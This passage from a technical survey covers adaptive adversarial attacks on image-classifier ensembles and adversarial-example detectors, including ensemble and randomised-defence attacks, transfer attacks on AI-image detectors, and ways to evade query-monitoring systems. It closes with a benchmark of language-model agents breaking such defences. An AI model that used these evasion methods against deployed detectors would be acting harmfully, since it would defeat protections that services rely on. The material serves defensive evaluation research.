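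Adding members did not always improve robustness either. With adversarially trained DVERGE networks at ε = 0.03, accuracy under the strongest version of MORA fell from 42.7% with three members to 39.4% with eight, although accuracy on clean images rose. Plain PGD was nearly as effective as MORA on these ensembles, except when they combined predictions by voting. With three voting members, accuracy was 55.4% under PGD and 38.2% under MORA.

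Ensemble defences still rely on low transferability between members. *Learning from Peers* (2025) compares a new training method with ADP, GAL and TRS, and tests how often images made against one member fool the others.

MORA's principle should also apply to detectors, with the defence's rejection rule replacing the classifiers' average. Under a majority vote, the attack would concentrate on the detectors that are easiest to evade. If a single detector is enough to reject an input, the attack must evade even the hardest one, so min-max weights are the better choice.

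### Orthogonal steps with many detectors

With weighted losses, a step towards meeting one condition can still undo another. Orthogonal PGD avoids this for one classifier and one detector by removing the part of a step that would change the other condition. The same algebra extends to several detectors, although what follows is a derivation and not an experimental result.

Let a be the gradient of the condition the attack is working on, and let the columns of a matrix B be the gradients of the conditions already met. The direction to use is

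d = a − B (BᵀB)⁻¹ Bᵀ a

This subtracts the part of a that is a linear combination of B's columns. The remainder, d, is perpendicular to every column, so a small step along −d leaves every met condition unchanged to first order. Each step of the attack needs one backward pass per detector and inverts a matrix with only one row per met condition.

Subtracting the projection onto each detector's gradient separately does not work unless those gradients are perpendicular. Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient of the attacker's loss is a = (1, 1, 1), and two detectors have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The separate projections of a are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and subtracting both gives (−1, 0, 1). A descent step in this direction does not lower the attacker's loss and raises both detectors' scores. The correct direction is (0, 0, 1), because a descent step along it lowers the loss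 and leaves both scores unchanged. If two detectors have almost identical gradients, BᵀB is close to singular, where the columns of B are the detectors' gradients, and the attacker should treat the two detectors as one.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a dozen detectors leave plenty of perpendicular directions. But these are useful only if they also help with the target. Suppose each detector's gradient has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with a, and the detectors' gradients are perpendicular to one another. The share of a's length that survives the projection is

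√(1 − 0.25m)

for m detectors. This is 87% for one detector, 71% for two, 50% for three and zero for four. With four detectors, a is an exact combination of their gradients, and the attack stops even though thousands of dimensions remain.

In that case, every small step that lowers the target's loss also raises at least one detector's score, so a different projection would not help. The attacker can still let scores rise if they are well below their thresholds. A detector with a score of −3.0 can tolerate a large increase, so the attack should leave it out of B until its score approaches zero. The attack can also allow steps that lower a detector's score. A better rule is therefore to find the direction closest to a that does not raise the score of any detector near its threshold. If every detector is near its threshold and their gradients block progress, the attacker has to accept a temporary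 alarm, as Selective PGD does, or restart from another point.

### Attacking a randomised ensemble

Against a defence that picks one member at random for each image, an attack on the average loss aims at a blend of all the members, however hard some of them are to fool. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works through the members one at a time. For linear classifiers it has four steps:

1. Start with no change to the image, and order the members by how often the defence uses them.
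2. For the next member, compute the direction and distance to its decision boundary.
3. Add that direction to the current change and rescale the result to the full budget. If the boundary lies within the budget, give the new direction enough weight for the rescaled change to cross it.
4. Keep the new change if the defence's expected accuracy does not rise. Then go on to the next member.

The attack on the average loss fooled neither classifier in the earlier two-pixel example, which had scores of 0.9 + δ₁ and 0.9 + δ₂ and an L2 budget of 1. ARC begins with (−1, 0), which fools one classifier and cuts expected accuracy to 50%. It then tries about (−0.11, −0.99), which fools the other classifier instead. Expected accuracy stays at 50%, so ARC keeps this change.

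For neural networks, ARC approximates each member by a linear function around the current image, finds the nearest boundary with another class, and takes a small step. It repeats this many times, recomputing the approximation at each step. Checking every class is slow when a dataset has many classes, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found that considering only four classes on CIFAR-100 made the attack more than 14 times faster without weakening it.

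ARC has a guarantee only for linear classifiers with two classes. If all members are correct on the clean image and some permitted change would fool at least one of them, ARC finds such a change, though not necessarily the one that fools the most members. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. The table compares one adversarially trained network with a randomised pair containing it, at ε = 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

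| Dataset | One network, PGD | Pair, average-loss attack | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On all three datasets, as on CIFAR-10, the average-loss attack made the pair look more robust than the single network, but ARC showed that the pair was less robust. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the defence used each network, the best policy under ARC was to use the first one every time, which amounts to having no ensemble.

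A defence that picks a detector at random is also vulnerable to an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose an image fools the classifier and one of three detectors, and the defence picks again for each submission. Each submission has a one-in-three chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

### Several attacks on each image

An attacker who knows nothing about the detectors can still vary the attack on the classifier and hope that one version evades detection. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) test detectors against this strategy in *MEAD*. They attack each image with four losses and discard the attempts that do not fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on an image only if it catches all the remaining attempts.

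Three of the losses measure how far the classifier's output has moved from the true label or from its original output. The fourth, based on Gini impurity, is

1 − √(p₁² + … + p_C²)

where p₁ to p_C are the class probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Maximising it therefore produces images that the classifier is unsure about, near the boundaries between classes, while cross-entropy tends to produce confident mistakes.

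The table shows why one loss is not enough. It gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images each detector must reject to catch 95% of attacks, so lower is better. The attacks use PGD under L1 limits, and the figures are averages over seven budgets.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Gini | All four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 25.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 82.1% | 49.9% | 95.4% |
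| Kernel density with dropout | 88.6% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| Image statistics | 75.7% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| MagNet (reconstruction error) | 93.5% | 93.2% | 93.7% |

Feature squeezing does much better against cross-entropy than against Gini, and the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality does the opposite. Testing either detector with the loss it handles better would give a misleadingly good result. Feature squeezing's figure for all four losses is slightly better than for Gini alone because the two tests cover different images. If the Gini attack fails on an image but another attack succeeds, the image counts only in the combined test.

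*MEAD* is a broader static test, not an adaptive one, and Granese and colleagues say their attacker does not know the detection method. A real attacker would also need several submissions, or some feedback, to find out which version passes. Some of the test's L∞ attacks allow changes of up to 0.5, enough to turn an image completely grey, so averages over all its budgets are hard to relate to realistic attacks. A poor result still counts against a detector.

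The opposite weaknesses of feature squeezing and local intrinsic dimensionality suggest combining detectors. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, proposed this as a reply to *MEAD*. They train one detector for each kind of attack and combine the outputs without further training. Since the defender does not know which attack to expect, the combined probability q should do well whichever detector turns out to be right:

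minimise over q, maximise over k:  cross-entropy of q under detector k's output

The cross-entropy is the sum of detector k's own uncertainty, which does not depend on q, and the KL divergence between its output and q. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues replace the original problem with an upper bound that separates these two terms, and then minimise only the largest divergence. They reused the rule in 2024. They report that on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the combination consistently outperforms the best individual detectors against several simultaneous attacks.

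Under this rule, an adaptive attacker should concentrate on the detector with the strongest alarm, as in a min-max attack. For the earlier outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined probability was 0.5. Lowering the three small values to 0.01 reduces it only to about 0.42, but lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 reduces it to 0.33. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues accept that no defence seems completely invulnerable to an attacker with enough inside knowledge, and designed their method mainly for attackers who have less.

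### Fooling detectors the attacker has never seen

Attacking several models together also helps an attacker who has no access to the real defence, because an image that fools many known models is more likely to fool an unknown one. *RAID* used this to build a public test set for detectors of AI-generated images. The attack used ten steps of PGD to maximise the unweighted average of seven such detectors' cross-entropy losses. More steps can fit the image too closely to the known detectors, and tripling the number of steps changed the results by less than 5 percentage points.

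The attack altered both real and synthetic images. *RAID* measures its success by the relative fall in a detector's AUC, so neither 20% nor the 77.6% for transfer between CLIP-based detectors is the share of images that fooled the detector. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank real images as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic ones.

The table gives the results at ε = 16/255 for five independently trained detectors that had no part in making the images.

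| Detector | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

Four simpler detectors, each a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network, lost between 12.6% and 27.7%. Part of the smaller losses may have little to do with the attack's optimisation, since random noise of comparable size reduced the AUC of the original seven detectors by 10% to 16% in a control experiment. Such noise cannot explain the results for DDA and OmniAID. The changes are fairly large, and *RAID* does not describe them as imperceptible. At 8/255, where the distortion is much smaller, the five detectors lost between 15.5% and 63.1%.

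Averaging the losses did not always produce the strongest attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers left out each of the seven detectors in turn and attacked the other six. The joint attack reduced one omitted convolutional detector's AUC by 73.5%, whereas an attack on a single closely related detector had reduced it by 99.3%. The other five detectors had evidently weakened the joint attack. But to exploit this, an attacker has to know which model is closely related to the target. Each attack on a single detector also left at least one of the others almost unaffected, whereas the joint attack reduced the AUC of every omitted detector by at least 54.7%.

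*RAID* also includes images made with a method designed for transfer. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* argues that an image transfers better if the loss is flat around it and if it lies close to the best adversarial image for each known model. Its Common Weakness Attack looks for images with both properties instead of only lowering the models' average performance. Flatness helps against an unknown detector because the image can still pass when the detector's thresholds and boundaries lie in slightly different places. An attacker with full access to the detectors doesn't need flatness, since an image that barely passes still succeeds.

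## Whether robust detection is possible, and how new detectors are tested

Adaptive attacks have beaten most published detectors, but this does not prove that every future detector will fail. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 and never rejects an image. Researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers, so a robust detector should be hard to build too.

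### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels or rejects each image. The system is robust on a clean image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either returns y or rejects the image. Requiring a correct label for x excludes systems that reject everything.

The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x. It then takes these steps:

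1. Run the system on x̂. If the system returns a label, return that label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust on x. If it accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Any accepted image x′ that the search finds also lies within ε of x:

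d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The label of x′ is therefore also y, so the classifier is right in every case. It makes no more mistakes on clean images than the original system, if rejecting a clean image counts as a mistake.

For example, let an "image" be a single number, with a clean cat at 0 and ε = 8. The system labels everything from −3 to 3 "cat" and everything from 9 upwards "dog", and rejects the rest. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it, and the classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where every accepted number is labelled "cat". If the attacker could move it to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might return "dog".

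Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a code can detect any two flipped bits, its codewords differ in at least three places, so choosing the nearest codeword corrects any single flipped bit.

The proof uses only the system's outputs, so it also covers ensembles. Detectors combined by voting, by averaging or by rejecting an input when any of them raises an alarm still form one system that accepts or rejects. If such an ensemble had 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 would also exist. The best classifier that Tramèr cites, trained without extra data, had about 79%.

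### What the theorem rules out

Nobody could run this classifier on real images. With ε = 8/255, the search covers nine levels for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10^(2931) images. A gradient search would be faster, but it could miss an accepted image for the same reasons that attacks miss adversarial examples, leaving the classifier to guess. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the construction is implausible, at least by this method.

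The theorem therefore shows that a robust detector would amount to a very slow robust classifier that needs no additional training data, not that robust detection is impossible. How surprising such a classifier would be depends on whether more computation could make classifiers more robust. Tramèr doubts it, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images while doing much worse on new ones, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only to label images after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

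Some limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. For certain artificial tasks, earlier work proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must fail on at least a share β of images at distance ε. Any equally accurate detector must therefore fail on at least β at distance 2ε. The paper gives this distance as ε/2, but its theorem supports only 2ε. Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute do not carry over, because the classifier built from a detector is too slow to contradict them.

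The argument also applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality. It therefore does not cover adversarial patches, in which the attacker can change one block of pixels by any amount. Researchers usually measure a patch by the size of its block, and that measure does not obey the inequality.

### Detectors with proofs of robustness

Tramèr also proves that, conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose the detector accepts an image x̂ that is within ε of the original image x but gets the wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ must then get that same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint,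 which exists under L2 and L∞ but not under some other measures.

This detector rejects clean images that lie close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images can fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy. It must also search through every nearby image.

Certified classifiers offer a practical approximation. For individual images, they can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the label. A detector can attempt this proof and reject the image if the proof fails. The proof can also fail for safe images, so the detector rejects more images than an exact search would.

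A certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues guarantees 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Tramèr's theorem implies that detectors with the same accuracy should be possible at 8/255 and 16/255, though they might be slow. A certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 guarantees 37% and 32% at those budgets and runs efficiently. The close match supports the idea that a rejection option roughly doubles the budget a defence can handle. But these are only two comparisons, and Tramèr considers the theorem less informative for certified defences because extra computation can clearly help prove robustness.

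No attack within the perturbation limit can push accuracy below a certified figure, so gradient masking cannot inflate that figure. But a certified accuracy of 37% leaves nearly two-thirds of images without a guarantee.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, the claimed robust accuracy was at least

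1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images)

Tramèr compared this figure with the accuracy of a leading robust classifier at half the budget. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The table gives some examples.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Leading classifier at half the budget |
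|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

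Most of the original papers had used only static attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2021. On CIFAR-10, their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and their detector missed up to 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of up to 20%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves 56% of inputs handled correctly. On MNIST, they claimed at least 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is well above the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another, and their attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

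This check can expose implausible claims, but a claim that passes it can still be false. The robustness claimed for the odds test was lower than the leading classifier's, so the claim passed, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the test's detection rate to 0% by matching logits.

The comparison also has to use current classifiers. In 2024 the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.7% accuracy at 8/255. A claim that a detector does better than that at 16/255 needs unusually strong evidence.

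### Training detectors against their own attackers

If robust detection is about as hard as robust classification, methods that improve classifiers may also improve detectors. Yin and colleagues used asymmetrical adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class. The "cat" detector learns to accept unaltered pictures of cats and to reject pictures of other things that an attack has altered to pass as cats. When the classifier labels an image "cat", that detector decides whether to accept it.

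This is a more principled defence than a statistic that happens to differ on static attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it in 2020, along with twelve other defences. The 90% claimed in the table would also have been 24 percentage points above the leading classifier's result.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a recent version of the same idea, with one adversarially trained network for all classes. On CIFAR-10, removing the adversarial training cut the AUC under adaptive attack from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%.

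The "signatures" in the paper's title, which are activation patterns typical of each class, contributed less. The training attack is designed to produce harder examples by imitating these patterns. Removing them raised the average AUC under PGD from 79.1% to 83.2% but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

### Four adaptive tests from 2026

The table shows how the designers of four recent detectors tested them. The results use different measures and are not directly comparable.

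| Detector | Attacker's access | Attack objective | Steps | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Full | Target label and low verifier score | 80 | 8/255 | Accepts 51% to 58% of successful attacks |
| Graph of hidden features | Full | Classifier loss minus detector loss | 1 to 100 | 8/255 | AUC of 84% to 91% |
| Responses to text prompts | Full for the model; attack allows for the detector | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AUC of 77% to 86% |
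| Statistical test on batches | Full | Classifier loss minus test statistic | 5 | 4/255 | Rejects 82% of batches of ten |

The test of the verifier was the most informative. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that every altered image stayed within the budget and counted how many of the successful attacks the detector accepted. They also attacked four simpler detectors directly, and these accepted at least 97% of successful attacks, so a basic fault in the attack is unlikely.

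Three attacks under the L∞ limit gave almost the same result on each dataset. All three use gradients, and one finishes with the same kind of PGD steps as another, so their agreement is weaker evidence against gradient masking than it seems. The paper does not report using restarts, a range of budgets or a gradient-free attack against the detector, so its tests could have missed moderate masking. Severe masking is less likely because the verifier was trained on seven-step PGD examples, and Gomes found only a small gap between PGD and AutoAttack for a classifier trained on PGD.

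Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 30% on CIFAR-10, based on the classifier's 7.0% clean error, 5.6% false alarms and 57.2% missed attacks. The robust accuracy cannot be much above 40%, because nearly every targeted attack fooled the classifier. The claim is therefore plausible, but the leading classifier of 2024 reached 73.7% at the same budget without rejecting any inputs. The networks and attacks differ, but a gap this large suggests that making the classifier itself robust is a better use of effort.

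Under an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74 on a 32×32 image, which is within the limit, but 5.2 on a 96×96 image, which exceeds it. The paper does not state the image size, but the verifier took four times as long per image on STL-10, which suggests that those images were 96×96.

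*GraphRectify* takes features from four layers of a classifier, compares them in a small graph, and reuses the resulting detector when the defender replaces the classifier. It reports an AUC of 83.6% under a one-step attack, 87.4% under 20 steps of PGD, 88.5% under a 40-step attack and 91.2% under a 100-step attack. This increase is a warning sign, because longer attacks should do at least as well as shorter ones.

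Gradient masking could cause this, but so could perturbation waste. Both losses have a fixed weight of 1, so the longer attacks may have kept making the classifier's mistake more confident. The AUC also includes attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Average accuracy over the four attacks was 9%, so up to 36% of the one-step images could have failed to fool the classifier, and the detector may score these as cleaner. Measuring the joint success rate at several weights would help separate these explanations.

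*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector for models that link images with text. It measures how closely an image matches 70 general prompts on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and how the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then scores the image from 43 numbers that summarise these responses. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was about 98% to 99% against static PGD and 82.4% when the attack took the detector into account. The average over three such detector-aware attacks was 79.3%.

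The paper does not state that attack's objective, number of steps or success rate against the classifier, so the remaining 79.3% could reflect robustness or a weak attack. The static results are even weaker evidence of robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using the model's highest class probability as the detection score gave an AUC above 99% against all five static attacks on one of the models, and beat the new detector on four of them. In the verifier experiments, the same kind of score had an AUC below 3% on CIFAR-10 under direct attack.

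### Judging a batch of images

*USAD* avoids the single-image problem by testing a whole batch of incoming images against a set of clean ones. Its two statistics compare how widely the images' features are spread and how the features vary under small random noise. The test rejects about 5% of clean batches. Tramèr's theorem does not directly apply, because the test does not have to identify the adversarial images in the batch.

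In the adaptive test, with batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, attacking the spread statistic cut its detection rate from 100% to 18.6%, and attacking the noise statistic cut its rate from 48.6% to 38.8%. When attacked directly, the combined test still rejected 81.8% of these batches and 99.8% of batches of 20.

This test is too weak to show whether the combination is really harder to evade. *USAD* sets all its iterative attacks to five steps, each one-fifth of the budget, much like the settings that made PGD look weak against Tianyu Pang and colleagues' diverse ensemble. Repeating the test with 50 or 100 steps and several weights would show whether the detection rate stays high.

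An attacker can also hide a few adversarial images among clean ones. When static PGD images made up 20% of a batch of 50, the combined test rejected only 35% of the batches. The spread statistic alone rejected 77.8%, so adding the noise statistic made the test less sensitive. A batch test may still help detect a large attack, but an attacker who needs only one image to get through has little reason to send many.

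### Watching a series of queries

A defender can also look for the queries an attacker makes while searching for an adversarial image. An attacker without access to the model's internals has to estimate gradients by submitting many slightly different versions of the same picture. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) stores a numerical summary of every past query and compares each new query with all of them. If the new query is too similar to a past one, the system repeats its earlier answer, so the attacker learns nothing new and an innocent user still gets a reply.

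One earlier system of this kind compared only queries from the same account, so attackers could evade it by spreading their queries over many accounts. Others compared queries from all users but relied on image hashes, which are short codes computed from the pixels. An adaptive attack called OARS evades these systems by adjusting its step sizes and resampling until its queries look different enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded against two hash-based systems in 37% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack and dataset.

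*AdvQDet* summarises images with CLIP's image encoder. Wang and colleagues trained it to give similar summaries to different versions of one image, including versions altered by five steps of PGD. They tested it against seven query-based attacks on five datasets, with a budget of about 13/255 and up to 100,000 queries per image. It detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, and none succeeded. OARS also failed every time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

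In the hardest test, the attacker knew everything about the detector but could still only query the classifier. The attack alternated one query-based step with ten PGD steps against the encoder to make successive queries look unrelated. Similarity fell slightly but still exceeded the threshold within the first five queries. This is encouraging, but the published result is a plot of similarity over 50 queries, with no attack success rate. The encoder was also trained against changes of only 8/255. Ruling out gradient masking in the encoder would require more PGD steps, restarts and a range of budgets.

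None of the paper's three performance measures counts false alarms, which could be common if people submit successive video frames or several shots of the same scene. Storing 100 million queries is manageable, at about 191 GB, but searching them could be slow. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 8.3 milliseconds. At the same rate, comparing it with all 100 million would take about 0.8 seconds, so a large service would need an approximate search.

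The method cannot stop an attacker who makes the adversarial image using a substitute model and submits it once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a detector for single images, but such a detector would face the difficulty Tramèr identified.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Many of these tests are weak because designing a good adaptive attack takes time and skill. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to its defence. Boytsov and colleagues' front end, which defeated AutoAttack but not BPDA, supports this conclusion for fixed sets of attacks. An AI agent could instead read a defence's code and design an attack for it.

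*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, measures whether agents built on language models can break adversarial-example defences. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defences broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the defences taken from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. These scores describe models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

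The results showed that agents could already automate some adaptive attacks, contrary to the 2020 conclusion. Evaluators can easily check a successful attack by running the defence on the altered images and measuring how far each image is from its original. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the agent, like a human evaluator, may have chosen a bad loss function or stopped too early.
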